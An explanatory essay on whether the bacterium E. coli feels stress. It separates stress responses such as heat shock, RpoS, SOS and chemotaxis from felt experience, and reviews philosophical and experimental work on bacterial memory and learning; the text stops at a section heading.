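# Does E. coli feel stress? Inferring bacterial experience from human experience

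## The claim that a bacterium feels stress

*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a rod-shaped bacterium about two micrometres long. It lives mainly in the intestines of humans and other warm-blooded animals. Most strains are harmless to their host, but a few cause food poisoning or other infections. Each bacterium is a single cell, so it has no brain and no neurons, which are themselves whole cells.

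Conditions around an E. coli cell can change fast. Popular Science's *Do Microbes Get Stressed?* traces one possible journey, from the gut of a cow through slaughter, packing and a freezer to the acid of a human stomach. The bacterium makes one set of protective proteins when the temperature jumps and another when it drops. Microbiologists call a cell under these conditions stressed. People also call themselves stressed before an exam or after a month of bad nights, and they mean something they feel, so it is natural to wonder whether the bacterium feels something too.

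Three expressions have to stay apart from the start. A *stressor* is a condition, such as heat, starvation or a toxin, that threatens an organism's survival or normal working. A *stress response* is the set of measurable changes by which an organism or cell reacts to a stressor, whether or not it feels anything. *Felt stress* is the unpleasant experience of being under strain, as humans know and report it. A few more general terms come up throughout the debate:

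| Term | Meaning | In *E. coli* | In a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting a condition and reacting to it, with no claim about experience | Electrical activity in the cell changes when a pad presses on it | The pupil narrows in bright light |
| Cognition | Taking in, storing and acting on information | The cell compares the present level of a chemical with the level a moment ago and steers accordingly | A cook remembers that the milk has run out and buys more |
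| Sentience | The capacity to have experiences, in particular ones that feel good or bad | No agreed example; heat that felt like something to the cell would be one | Having a toothache |
| Functional valence | A tendency to approach or avoid | Swimming towards sugar and away from harmful chemicals | A hand jerks back from a hot pan |
| Felt valence | Pleasantness or unpleasantness | No agreed example; a harmful chemical that was unpleasant to the cell would be one | The hurt of the burn |

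In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) take this broad definition of cognition from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth and report that their opponents can accept it too. Those opponents are the psychologist Arthur Reber and his colleagues, whose theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), holds that all living cells are sentient. Robinson and colleagues argue that something can process information in this way without having any experiences, and they object that CBC's defenders use "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and "intelligence" as near-synonyms. The objection is serious because, if cognition and sentience were the same thing, chemotaxis (movement guided by changes in the concentration of chemicals) would come close to settling whether *E. coli* is sentient without any argument about feeling.

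### The inference in five steps

People who pass from human stress to bacterial stress seldom write out their reasoning. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In humans, a stress response comes with felt stress.
2. *E. coli* has a stress response.
3. The human response and the bacterial response are of the same kind.
4. Responses of the same kind have the same accompaniments.
5. So *E. coli* feels stress.

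The evidence for premise 1 comes from people's reports of their state, compared with measurements of their hormones, heart rate and behaviour. It matters whether "comes with" means always or only often. If humans sometimes have the response and feel nothing, the response does not guarantee the feeling, and finding a similar response in a bacterium does not show whether the bacterium feels anything. Experiments on threat responses that people do not feel therefore bear directly on this premise.

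Premise 2 is a matter for laboratory microbiology, and neither side disputes it.

Premise 3 requires comparing the two responses. A biologist can ask whether they do the same job, work by the same mechanism, or were inherited from a common ancestor. These questions can have different answers. For example, a bee's wing and a bat's wing do the same job, but the two animals' last common ancestor had no wings.

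No experiment tests premise 4 directly, because it is a principle about when to infer that an unknown case shares a property with a known one. A well-supported theory of what produces feeling could back it up. A case in which the response occurs without the feeling would count against it.

The phrase "of the same kind" must mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4 for the argument to work. If it means that the two responses do the same job, countering a threat to the organism, premise 3 looks reasonable, but premise 4 becomes the bold claim that whatever does this job comes with feeling. If it means that the responses are alike in every respect, including feeling, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 assumes the conclusion. A defender needs a sense between these two, strong enough to imply feeling but modest enough that a biologist could establish it without already knowing whether the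 bacterium feels. If nobody finds one, this argument fails, but *E. coli* might still feel stress for reasons unrelated to the human case.

### How the word "stress" changed its meaning

In everyday English, "stress" meant hardship or pressure long before scientists used the word. Nineteenth-century physicists and engineers defined it as the force on a material divided by the area over which it acts, or σ = *F*/*A*. They used a separate word, "strain", for the resulting deformation. Saying that a steel cable is under stress means only that it is carrying a load.

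Microbiologists still use the word this way when they study the cell as a physical object. *Cell biomechanics and mechanobiology in bacteria* describes what happens when the liquid around *E. coli* suddenly becomes more dilute. Pressure inside the cell and stress in its outer envelope both rise, and channels in the envelope stretch open and let dissolved material out. *Physical communication pathways in bacteria* distinguishes the tensile stress along a squeezed *E. coli* cell from the hoop stress around it, as an engineer would for a pipe. The first review also describes mechanical stresses as "experienced" by clusters of protein in the envelope, where "experienced" can only mean "undergone".

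The physiologist Hans Selye applied the word to the body's reaction instead of the load. In 1936 he reported that rats exposed to cold, surgical injury, exhausting exercise or toxic doses of drugs all developed much the same changes, including enlarged adrenal glands, a shrunken thymus and stomach ulcers. He later named this common reaction "stress" and its cause a "stressor". An engineer would have called the reaction strain, and Selye later remarked that he would have too if his English had been better. Stress in his sense was a bodily reaction that a physiologist could detect by weighing a rat's glands, and Selye pointed out that it also occurs in patients under deep anaesthesia.

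From the 1960s, Richard Lazarus and other psychologists added the person's point of view, arguing that whether a situation is stressful depends on how someone judges it against their means of coping. On the Perceived Stress Scale, a 1983 questionnaire that researchers still use widely, people report how often in the past month they have felt nervous and "stressed", so their scores measure a feeling, or at least a report of one.

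Microbiologists adopted the physiological sense of "stress", not the psychological one. They call heat, acid and starvation stresses, and the genes that a cell switches on when exposed to them make up its stress response. These terms apply whether or not the cell has a point of view.

Because "stress" has several meanings, a speaker can start an argument with one and finish it with another. For example, someone might argue that stress is unpleasant and the culture in this flask is under stress, so the culture is undergoing something unpleasant. The first premise is true of what the questionnaire measures, and the second is true in the microbiologist's sense. Replacing the word with its definition each time makes the change of meaning clear. The premises become "the experience of being under strain is unpleasant" and "the bacteria in this flask are making heat-shock proteins", and nothing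 follows from them about how the bacteria feel.

Even experts can easily make this slip when speaking informally. Vincent Fischetti, who headed a bacteriology laboratory at Rockefeller University, told Popular Science that humans experience emotional stress and that bacteria "may do so in a different way". Grammatically, "do so" means "experience emotional stress". But his explanation covered only the stress response. He described molecules that bacteria release to kill or activate their neighbours, and the changes these molecules cause in the cells that receive them.

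### "Bacteria have feelings, too"

The verb "feel" causes the same problem, as a press release from August 2017 shows step by step. The release was based on a careful study of electrical signals. In *Voltage-gated calcium flux mediates Escherichia coli mechanosensation*, Bruni, Weekley and colleagues (2017) gave *E. coli* cells genes for proteins that glow when calcium levels or the voltage across the membrane change. They stuck the cells to glass, watched them in liquid, and then covered them with a soft gel pad. Under the pad, the median brightness of the calcium sensor rose by 54%. In a comparison of separate groups, cells under a pad averaged 3.8 times as many voltage peaks as cells in liquid. The calcium signal followed the voltage signal by about 0.7 seconds, which fits the idea that the voltage change lets the calcium in.

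Contact with the pad also changed the amounts of certain proteins in the cell. Blocking the voltage and calcium signals altered this effect, and inducing calcium flux reproduced it. The researchers did not know what the calcium acts on inside the cell. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Genome-Wide Functional Screen for Calcium Transients in Escherichia coli* (Luder, Bruni and Kralj, 2021), still described the molecules involved in bacterial calcium signalling as far less well understood than those in animals, plants and fungi.

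Bruni and colleagues wrote of cells that "sense" their mechanical surroundings and of a bacterial "sense of touch". Both phrases are fair summaries of the data if read as claims about sensing. The university's press office went a little further, writing that bacteria can "feel" their environment in a way similar to humans, under the headline *Bacteria have feelings, too* (CU Boulder, 2017). Feeling a surface means detecting it by contact, which a fingertip can do and, at a stretch, so can a pressure gauge, whereas having feelings means having emotions, or at least experiences. The experiment did not investigate emotions or experiences, and the body of the release does not discuss them.

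The headline is a pun on a stock phrase, and probably nobody at the university meant it as a finding. The same release appeared elsewhere without the pun, as *Bacteria can feel their surroundings* (2017), and NIGMS, the US government institute that supported the work, wrote that bacteria sense touch using electrical signals.

The electrical signals in E. coli loosely resemble those in nerve cells, and someone defending the headline could appeal to that resemblance, which would be premise 3 in the five-step argument. In both cases a change in voltage leads to an inflow of calcium. But Bruni and colleagues point out that the bacterial signals vary widely in size and duration, and that no fixed voltage threshold reliably triggers the calcium inflow, whereas a nerve impulse is a standard event that either occurs or does not. Many of the bacterial signals lasted between three and six seconds,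 while a nerve impulse lasts a few thousandths of a second. Even a perfect match would not establish premise 4. Physiologists routinely record touch neurons firing in anaesthetised animals, so activity in a sensory neuron is not by itself a feeling of touch.

More recent coverage tends to include a disclaimer. Georgia Tech's online news item *Scientists Found That Bacteria Can Remember Stress Even Though They Have No Brains* (June 2026) describes *E. coli* cells that changed how quickly they grew after nutrient levels had repeatedly risen and fallen. Its first sentence notes that bacteria have no memories in the human sense, but a few lines later it describes the cells as carrying traces of "past hardship" and using "experience" to prepare for what is coming.

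### What "the cell is stressed" can mean

A microbiologist who says a cell is stressed might be speaking figuratively, describing the cell's state, or reporting what the cell experiences.

Some talk about bacteria is plainly figurative. Joel Kralj, the senior researcher on the 2017 study, suggested in the press release that a drug might "cut their hands off so they can no longer feel". But microbiologists use "stressed" literally. They measure stress, disagree about it and sometimes find they were mistaken, as when a culture they took to be starving turns out to be growing normally. Evidence such as a gene-expression assay could not refute a metaphor in this way.

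In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2014) defends a literal reading of peer-reviewed reports that neurons prefer, fruit flies decide and bacteria communicate. Many philosophers would object that such verbs properly apply only to humans or to creatures very like them. Figdor draws on linguistics to answer them. The meaning of "pirouette" includes ballet dancers, so a planet pirouettes only figuratively, but "rotate" applies literally to both planets and dancers. If psychological verbs were only for humans, she argues, they should resemble "pirouette" in being rare, highly specific and odd when applied to anything else, but they are more like "rotate". In general, she holds, a verb refers to the same activity even when the things that perform it differ enormously.

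Figdor calls the resulting view Literalism. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post on her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she explains that such statements can be true or false, but she does not say that they are true. A literalist can take "bacteria decide" at face value and still conclude from the evidence that bacteria do not decide.

Figdor's critics think she has overlooked simpler options. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Pieces of Mind* objects that she reaches Literalism by eliminating rivals but leaves one out, namely that a bacterial capacity might resemble the human one and be complete in its own way without being the same capacity. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on the book, holds that most of these uses extend older senses of the words, possibly senses that concern only behaviour. The critics seem to be right about "stressed",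 since the word has historically had a separate sense of this kind. But both sides agree that "the cell is stressed" can be literally true of *E. coli*, and that experiments can show that it is.

The biologist Michael Levin has proposed what the claim might mean if taken literally. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) defines stress as a system's response to the difference between its current state and a setpoint, the state towards which it regulates itself. In the simplest version, stress grows with the distance between the two, and the system acts to reduce that distance. A cell whose interior becomes more acidic than the level it normally maintains is stressed in this sense until it restores that level. Levin measures a system's cognitive capacity by the range of things that can stress it. In the journal version of *TAME*, a lone cell might be stressed by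 the wrong acidity around it, while the cells of a transplanted salamander limb respond jointly to having the wrong number of fingers.

A computer model shows how little this definition requires. In *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, Shreesha and Levin (2024) simulated an embryo as a grid of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that had to rearrange themselves into a picture of a smiling face. A cell's stress was 1 if it was in the wrong place and 0 if it was in the right one. Stressed cells moved until correctly placed cells blocked their way. In one version of the model, a blocked cell could pass its stress to its neighbours, which then opened a path, and populations with this ability reached the target faster. Shreesha and Levin describe the misplaced cells as having "a sense of restlessness". *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* reports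 a related simulation in which the researchers forced the stress variable to zero, which they described as giving the tissue an anti-anxiety drug.

The grid cells fully meet the functional definition of stress, since each has a target, an error and a tendency to reduce the error. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that a 1 in a computer's memory feels bad. Something can therefore have functional stress without feeling stress, because the definition requires only a distance from a target and a correction, not an experience. To use Figdor's verbs again, whatever pirouettes also rotates, but we can't infer that something is dancing from the fact that it rotates.

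A defender of bacterial feeling could reasonably reply that a real cell can die, whereas a simulated one has nothing at stake, and that perhaps functional stress comes with feeling only in living things. That may be true, but it adds the premise that being alive makes the difference. This premise needs its own support, which CBC's supporters try to provide. Levin's wording does not supply it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* calls the stress signal "unpleasant" to the parts of the body that receive it, but it defines stress as a gap between current state and setpoint, and nothing in that definition implies unpleasantness.

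Neuroscience has already had a similar confusion, over the word "fear". In a standard experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a mild electric shock, and soon the tone alone makes it freeze. Psychologists named the procedure fear conditioning. Joseph LeDoux, who traced the brain circuits involved, was among those who called them the "fear system", and most readers reasonably assumed that this system produces fear. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) calls the name a mistake. The circuits detect threats and produce defensive reactions, but on his account different processes produce the feeling of being afraid.

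LeDoux also asked veterans of the field what they had meant by "fear". The four who answered, among them Robert Rescorla and Michael Fanselow, all said that the term was defined by observable events and did not refer to a conscious feeling. Few people outside the field could have known that. When researchers reported that a woman with damage to the amygdala, the brain region at the centre of the supposed fear system, could still feel fear, leading journals ran dramatic headlines. In LeDoux's view, the result surprised only people who had taken the name "fear system" literally. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) recalls that hosts kept introducing him as the discoverer of how the amygdala produces feelings of fear, however often he drew the distinction. He notes that misleading names do less harm in other fields, and gives the example of the gene called hedgehog,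 which nobody thinks contains a hedgehog.

He proposes keeping "fear" for the feeling and using "threat conditioning" and "defensive survival circuits" for the rest. Microbiologists are less to blame than he thinks he is, because "stress" already had established meanings that didn't involve feeling when they adopted it. But general readers still usually take "stress" to mean a feeling, so "stress response" misleads them in much the same way "fear system" did.

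LeDoux extends the point to bacteria, which in his view do not approach food out of hunger or swim away from harmful molecules out of fear. He argues that approach and avoidance are movements that help an organism survive whether or not it feels anything. A biologist can therefore describe the behaviour of *E. coli* in full without using words for feelings, but this does not prove that the feelings are absent. LeDoux allows that some animals probably have conscious experiences, and he offers no separate test for a single cell.

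## What E. coli does when conditions turn bad

*E. coli* responds to most stressors by changing which proteins it makes. It has about 4,300 genes and uses only some of them at any time. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, and ribosomes build a protein from the copy. The copying enzyme, RNA polymerase, needs a detachable part called a sigma factor to find the start of a gene. The sigma factor recognises a short stretch of DNA just ahead of the gene. *E. coli* has seven kinds of sigma factor. The most common, sigma-70, directs the polymerase to the genes for everyday growth. The other six direct it to other sets of genes, so an increase in any one of them switches on a whole set together.

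The microbiologist Kathryn Boor writes that sigma factors "essentially reprogram" the polymerase (quoted in Tomasik 2017, *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*). Her example is the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which uses a single sigma factor to turn on more than 200 genes after heat, acid, ethanol, salt or starvation.

### Heat shock, step by step

In *E. coli*, sigma-32 controls the response to heat. Proteins are long chains that work only when folded into the right shape, and heat unfolds them. Unfolded chains then stick together in clumps that can kill the cell. To limit this damage, the cell keeps a stock of chaperones, proteins that hold unfolded chains and help them refold, and proteases, which cut up chains beyond repair. Sigma-32 turns on the genes for both.

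A cell growing at 30 °C contains at most a few dozen copies of sigma-32. The chaperones DnaK and DnaJ bind to it and keep it away from RNA polymerase. The membrane protease FtsH destroys half of any batch in about a minute.

When the temperature jumps to 42 °C, proteins all over the cell begin to unfold, and chaperones bind to them. This leaves fewer chaperones to hold sigma-32, so it survives longer and joins RNA polymerase, which starts copying the heat-shock genes. Heat also directly increases the production of sigma-32. The RNA that encodes it folds back on itself in a way that hinders ribosomes, and warmth loosens the fold.

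The new chaperones end the response. Once there are enough to deal with the unfolded proteins, the spare ones bind sigma-32 again, and FtsH resumes destroying it. In 1987, David Straus, William Walter and Carol Gross tracked sigma-32 levels in cultures moved from 30 to 42 °C. The levels rose about fifteen- to twentyfold within about five minutes, then fell to two or three times the original level, although the temperature stayed at 42 °C. Researchers later estimated from whole-genome surveys that sigma-32 controls around a hundred genes.

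Two further results support this account over the simpler idea that the cell senses temperature directly and switches on its chaperone genes. Dawn Parsell and Robert Sauer showed in 1989 that *E. coli* produces a similar response at an ordinary temperature if it is full of a protein that cannot fold properly, so unfolded protein is enough to start the response. And in mutants with faulty DnaK or DnaJ, sigma-32 lasts longer than it should and the response fails to shut off on time, as must happen if those chaperones normally shut it off. This is a clear case of stress in Levin's functional sense, because the cell's present state differs from its normal one and the response closes that gap.

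### Starvation, broken DNA and peroxide

Another sigma factor, RpoS, controls what microbiologists call the general stress response. A well-fed cell makes RpoS all the time but destroys it almost at once. Starvation, high salt, acid and cold slow its destruction or speed up its production in different ways, so RpoS accumulates. Harald Weber and colleagues estimated in 2005 that RpoS controls, directly or indirectly, up to a tenth of the genes in *E. coli*. Some of these genes' products wrap and shield the DNA, and others break down peroxides or help the cell retain water. The cell becomes smaller, rounder and hardier, and mostly stops growing.

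Starvation for amino acids also produces a faster signal, a small molecule called ppGpp. When a carrier molecule arrives at a ribosome without an amino acid, RelA, an enzyme attached to the ribosome, starts making ppGpp, and its level in the cell rises many times over within minutes. ppGpp binds to RNA polymerase and reduces the production of new ribosomes, which use more of a growing cell's resources than anything else it makes. It also increases the activity of genes for making amino acids and helps RpoS accumulate.

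The SOS response deals with damaged DNA. Ultraviolet light and some antibiotics leave stretches of DNA single-stranded, and a protein called RecA forms filaments along them. Normally a repressor, LexA, keeps about forty genes off. Contact with a RecA filament makes LexA cut itself in two, which turns the genes on. Their products repair DNA, delay cell division until the repair is done and, if damage persists, copy past it with many errors. When no single-stranded DNA remains, the filaments fall apart, LexA builds up again and the genes turn off.

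OxyR, a protein that detects hydrogen peroxide, is simpler still. Peroxide causes a bond to form between two sulphur-containing parts of the protein. The bond changes OxyR's shape, which allows it to turn on genes for enzymes that destroy peroxide. OxyR also turns on the gene for glutaredoxin, a protein that breaks the bond and so resets OxyR.

These systems overlap enough that one stressor can prepare a cell for another, an effect known as cross-protection. In 1988 Dawn Jenkins, Joan Schultz and Abdul Matin starved *E. coli* of glucose or nitrogen and then exposed it to 57 °C or to concentrated hydrogen peroxide. The starved cells survived either treatment better than growing cells did, despite no earlier exposure to heat or peroxide. Longer starvation gave more protection, up to about four hours. A drug that stops protein production abolished the effect, so the protection depends on proteins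 the cell makes while starving. Much of it depends on RpoS, which turns on defences against both heat and peroxide regardless of which stressor raised its level.

### Steering by chemotaxis

Making new proteins takes minutes, but a swimming cell can leave a bad place in seconds. *E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight run. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a roughly random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown, who tracked single cells under a microscope in 1972, found that a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell cannot aim, but it gets to better places because runs in a good direction last longer.

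The biologist Dennis Bray, quoted by Tomasik, writes that *E. coli* detects around fifty chemicals. It swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from acids, heavy metals and various toxins. Less than one part in ten million of the amino acid aspartate is enough to change how it swims.

The signal passes from the receptors to the motors in a short chain of reactions:

1. Receptors cross the cell's inner membrane. The outer end of a receptor binds a chemical, and the inner end holds an enzyme, CheA.
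2. An active receptor makes CheA attach a phosphate group to itself. CheA passes the phosphate to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY carrying a phosphate drifts through the cell to a motor, binds to it and makes clockwise rotation, and so a tumble, more likely.
4. Another protein, CheZ, keeps stripping the phosphate off CheY, so the signal dies away within a fraction of a second unless CheA renews it.

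An attractant makes the receptors less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell runs for longer before it tumbles. A repellent has the opposite effect.

This chain alone cannot steer a cell usefully. A cell that tumbled less whenever it met sugar would swim straight on in any sugary liquid, even away from the richest part. It needs to respond to a rising concentration. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated in 1972 that bacteria do this by comparing concentrations over time. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a uniform solution with more attractant. The concentration was the same at both ends of each cell, yet the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming up a gradient.

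### How the cell compares present with past

The record of the past lies in methyl groups, small chemical tags on the inner part of each receptor. An enzyme called CheR adds them and another, CheB, removes them. The more tags a receptor has, the more active it tends to be. A simple model captures the consequences. Let *m* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *a* the receptor's activity, from 0 (never active) to 1 (always active). Suppose that CheR works only on inactive receptors, at a rate *k*R, and CheB only on active ones, at a rate *k*B. Then

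d*m*/d*t* = *k*R(1 − *a*) − *k*B·*a*

Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *k*R(1 − *a*\*) = *k*B·*a*\*. Moving the terms in *a*\* to one side gives *k*R = (*k*R + *k*B)·*a*\*, and so

*a*\* = *k*R/(*k*R + *k*B)

With *k*R = 0.1 and *k*B = 0.2 methyl groups per second, the resting activity is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The formula doesn't include the amount of attractant, so once the concentration stops changing, a cell returns to the same activity and the same rate of tumbling whether attractant is scarce or plentiful. Biologists call this exact adaptation.

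The same numbers show what happens after a change. The activities in the second and third rows are arbitrary examples:

| Situation | *a* | Methyl groups added per second | Removed per second | d*m*/d*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings constant | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Attractant has just risen | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.020 | +0.070 |
| Attractant has just fallen | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.120 | −0.080 |

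When attractant rises, activity drops at once and the cell tumbles less often. Methyl groups then slowly accumulate until activity returns to one third. When attractant falls, activity jumps, the cell tumbles more often, and methyl groups are gradually removed until activity returns to the same level.

To see where the comparison comes in, let *m*L be the methylation at which a receptor would be at its resting activity in the present concentration of attractant. More attractant means a higher *m*L. For small departures, activity is roughly

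*a* − *a*\* = *s*(*m* − *m*L)

where *s* is a positive constant. The quantity *m*L depends on the concentration now. The actual methylation *m* lags behind, because CheR and CheB are slow, so it reflects the concentration over the past several seconds. Activity, and through it the motor, depends on the difference between them. In this sense, and no richer one, the cell compares the present with the past.

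The lag also determines how long the record lasts. Substituting *a*\* into the first equation gives d*m*/d*t* = (*k*R + *k*B)(*a*\* − *a*). After a sudden change, the departure from resting activity therefore shrinks at a rate of *s*(*k*R + *k*B). If *s* is 0.5, that rate is 0.15 per second, and about a fifth of the effect remains after ten seconds. If the cell keeps swimming into better conditions, methylation never catches up. When *m*L climbs by 0.03 per second, activity settles where methylation climbs at the same speed, at 0.33 − 0.03/0.3, or about 0.23. Runs stay long as long as the climb continues.

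Real cells behave much like this. A video that Tomasik cites describes the cell as comparing about one second of sensing with the three seconds before it. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested the model's main prediction by making *E. coli* produce from half to fifty times the usual amount of CheR. In the equations this changes *k*R, which should alter the resting activity but leave adaptation exact. The cells' resting rate of tumbling and adaptation time both changed greatly, but after adapting, the cells still returned almost precisely to their starting rate.

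Robinson and colleagues point out that a few reactions and a fairly simple set of equations account for all of this behaviour. They write that a bacterium makes no choice, because its decisions are "determined by its current state". It can still have a memory, since *m* is part of that state and carries information about the past.

The memory may adjust to circumstances. *E. coli* cells that have already crossed uneven concentrations of attractant adapt faster afterwards and drift up gradients more quickly, according to *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology*. The benefit is greatest when the memory lasts about as long as the fluctuations the cell has encountered.

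### Memory over hours and generations

Whether bacteria remember anything for longer depends partly on what counts as memory. *Memory in Microbes* proposes that any behaviour that depends on a cell's history reflects a form of memory, even if the dependence is incidental, and calls this position potentially controversial. By that definition, nearly every cell has some memory. Scanlon, Shanahan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the concept of bacterial memory*, more cautiously describe an imprint of past events that resembles a form of memory. To be useful, a memory also has to last about as long as the time between the occasions when the cell needs it.

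In *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, for example, Lambert and Kussell (2014) switched *E. coli* back and forth between two sugars, glucose and lactose. Cells need special proteins to use lactose, and when they first encounter it, they stop growing while they make these proteins. The proteins are stable, so they remain after the lactose is gone, and daughter cells share them at each division. When lactose returned within one to ten generations, the pause was much shorter. The effect is limited because each division halves the stock. If production stops entirely, a descendant has about 3% of the original stock after five generations and 0.1% after ten. Lambert and Kussell also found that the genes for these proteins stayed on for a while after the lactose was gone.

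Iron can play a similar role. *E. coli* sometimes moves across surfaces in a collective swarm, and cells that have swarmed before do it more readily the next time. UT Austin's *Bacteria Store Memories and Pass Them on for Generations* attributes this to the amount of iron in the cell, which daughters inherit. The effect lasts at least four generations (about two hours, according to Scientific American) and is gone by the seventh. *Metabolic rearrangement enables adaptation of microbial growth* reports that *E. coli* adjusts gradually to a new temperature because its metabolism has to rearrange itself, and that this rearrangement amounts to a transient memory of the old temperature.

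The most ambitious claim comes from the 2026 study of growth under repeated changes of food, by Josiah Kratz, Fangwei Si, Huijing Wang and Shiladitya Banerjee, of Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech. They kept cells in a "mother machine", a chip with channels so narrow that bacteria line up in single file while fresh liquid flows past. Naked Science's *У кишечной палочки обнаружили аналог долгосрочной памяти*, a Russian news report, describes the design. The cells were MG1655, a standard laboratory strain. Their food alternated between a poor one, sodium acetate, and a rich one, glucose with eleven amino acids, and a full cycle took one, two, three, four or six hours. A camera photographed the channels every two minutes, and software calculated the growth of about 30,000 individual cells.

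Cells with a history of fast cycles sped up their growth sooner when rich food returned than cells with a history of slow ones. But while rich food lasted, the fast-cycle cells grew more slowly than cells that had always had plenty. The study's preprint, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*, presents this as an unavoidable trade-off between growing as fast as possible and adapting as fast as possible.

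"Power-law" describes how the influence of the past fades. If it faded exponentially, a memory with a time constant of ten minutes would drop to 0.25% after an hour. Under a power law of the form 1/(1 + *t*/10), with *t* in minutes, 14% is left after an hour and 5% after three. Such a memory has no single duration, and Naked Science reports that the cells' growth reflected events from five minutes to several hours earlier. The researchers suggest that ribosomes are responsible. If a cell has several pools of ribosomes, and some shut down quickly in poor food while others shut down slowly, the pools together fade roughly as a power law. The researchers suspect that ppGpp controls the balance between the pools. This model fits the measurements but has not been tested directly.

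Carnegie Mellon University's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* says that the cells learn. Kratz argues there that they respond differently to different frequencies of change, which takes a more complex memory than anyone had shown before. He adds that the equations for the cell have the same form as a kind of artificial neural network, with nutrients as the input, the ribosome pools in the middle and growth as the output. This similarity is mathematical, and many physical systems with several slow variables would share it.

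*Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025), a review of claims about memory and learning in living and non-living matter, warns that experiments on bacteria need controls for many possible sources of false positives. One source here could be the length of the last famine. A cell that has just come through a short famine has had less time to shut down its ribosomes, so it would recover faster regardless of what happened earlier. To test whether cells remember the pattern of famines or only the last one, experiments need to compare cells that had the same final famine but different histories before it. Even an effect of the last famine alone would be memory in the broad sense, and the finding that growth depends on more than the present food looks secure.

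Kratz also says that when a cell survives stress, its granddaughters can behave differently. Inherited proteins make that plausible, as the lactose experiment shows, but the stressor in his study was poor food. Carnegie Mellon University lists antibiotics and other stressors as future work.

### Does *E. coli* learn by association?

Psychologists separate simple changes in responsiveness from associative learning. Habituation means responding less to a repeated stimulus, and sensitisation means responding more. Few people dispute that bacteria do both. Tomasik quotes the cognition researcher Pamela Lyon, who counts adaptation in chemotaxis as an example. Tomasik also quotes a 2008 paper by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues that describes *E. coli* cells reacting more strongly to a phosphate shortage if they have been through one before.

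Associative learning is more demanding. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog heard a sound before it was fed, and after enough pairings it salivated at the sound alone. The link came from the dog's history, so a dog with a different history would have learned a different link. The 2026 growth experiment didn't test this, because its only signal was the food itself and no other signal came before it.

The dispute about bacteria is largely about two studies of anticipation. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it encounters warmth first and then a lack of oxygen. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie found that warmth alone makes the cell begin to switch its genes over to life without oxygen, even while oxygen is plentiful. They then grew bacteria for many generations in a device where warmth was followed by more oxygen, and this response to warmth weakened considerably. A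 year later Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported something similar for two sugars. *E. coli* meets lactose before maltose in the gut, and lactose partly switches on the genes for maltose. After some 500 generations with lactose but no maltose, lactose no longer switched on those genes.

Reber and his colleagues credit bacteria with associative learning. Robinson and colleagues reply that there is no convincing evidence for it and attribute the association to natural selection. In their view, mutations that happened to link warmth to the low-oxygen genes spread because the two conditions so often occurred together, and every cell inherits the link. The experiments favour this view, since changing the response took generations of selection and no individual cell changed it through experience. Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*,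 defend the other side and call the same behaviour "long-term memory stored by generations". That is a fair description of a lineage, but no single bacterium here learned the association the way Pavlov's dog did.

Lyon notes that both teams interpreted their results as associative learning, but she thinks it is undecided whether this counts as genuine conditioning. Fernando and colleagues wrote in 2008 that nobody had shown that a bacterium can learn an association within its own lifetime.

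Nothing in chemistry rules out learning by a single cell. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, distinguish learning through evolution from learning through a cell's own physiology. They show in a mathematical model that slightly extending a common form of metabolic control would let a cell learn statistical features of its surroundings and act on them. Prakash, Varela and colleagues, in *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria*, built a learning rule into living *E. coli*, using the ratio between different small rings of DNA to store what the cells had been trained on. Because this ability was engineered, it is little evidence of what wild *E. coli* can do.

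A convincing test would pair a harmless signal with a stressor within one cell's lifetime, then check whether the signal alone triggers the stress response. It would also need a control group of cells that received the same signal and stressor at unrelated times. Without that group, a cell that has become more reactive to everything could be mistaken for one that has learned. Fernando and colleagues raise this doubt about a well-known 1979 experiment in which *Paramecium*, a much larger and more complex single-celled organism, seemed to learn that a vibration signaled an electric shock.

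### Electrical signals

*E. coli* also responds to touch with a signal that acts faster than changes in gene activity. In the 2017 experiment by Bruni and colleagues, pressing a soft pad on the cells set off voltage changes and an inflow of calcium. Joel Kralj, the study's senior author, had already reported voltage spikes in single *E. coli* cells in 2011 with other colleagues, although CU Boulder described the 2017 result as probably the first record of electrical excitability in individual bacteria. The 2017 study added the link to mechanical contact and calcium.

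How these signals relate to the stress responses is still unclear. According to CU Boulder, the few cells that survive a dose of antibiotic tend to have unusual electrical activity. This activity could be a cause of their survival or a side effect of being nearly dormant. A change in membrane voltage can affect many parts of a bacterium at once, because this voltage helps drive the flagellar motors, the production of ATP (the cell's energy carrier) and many of the pumps that move substances in and out.

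### How far the pathways are integrated

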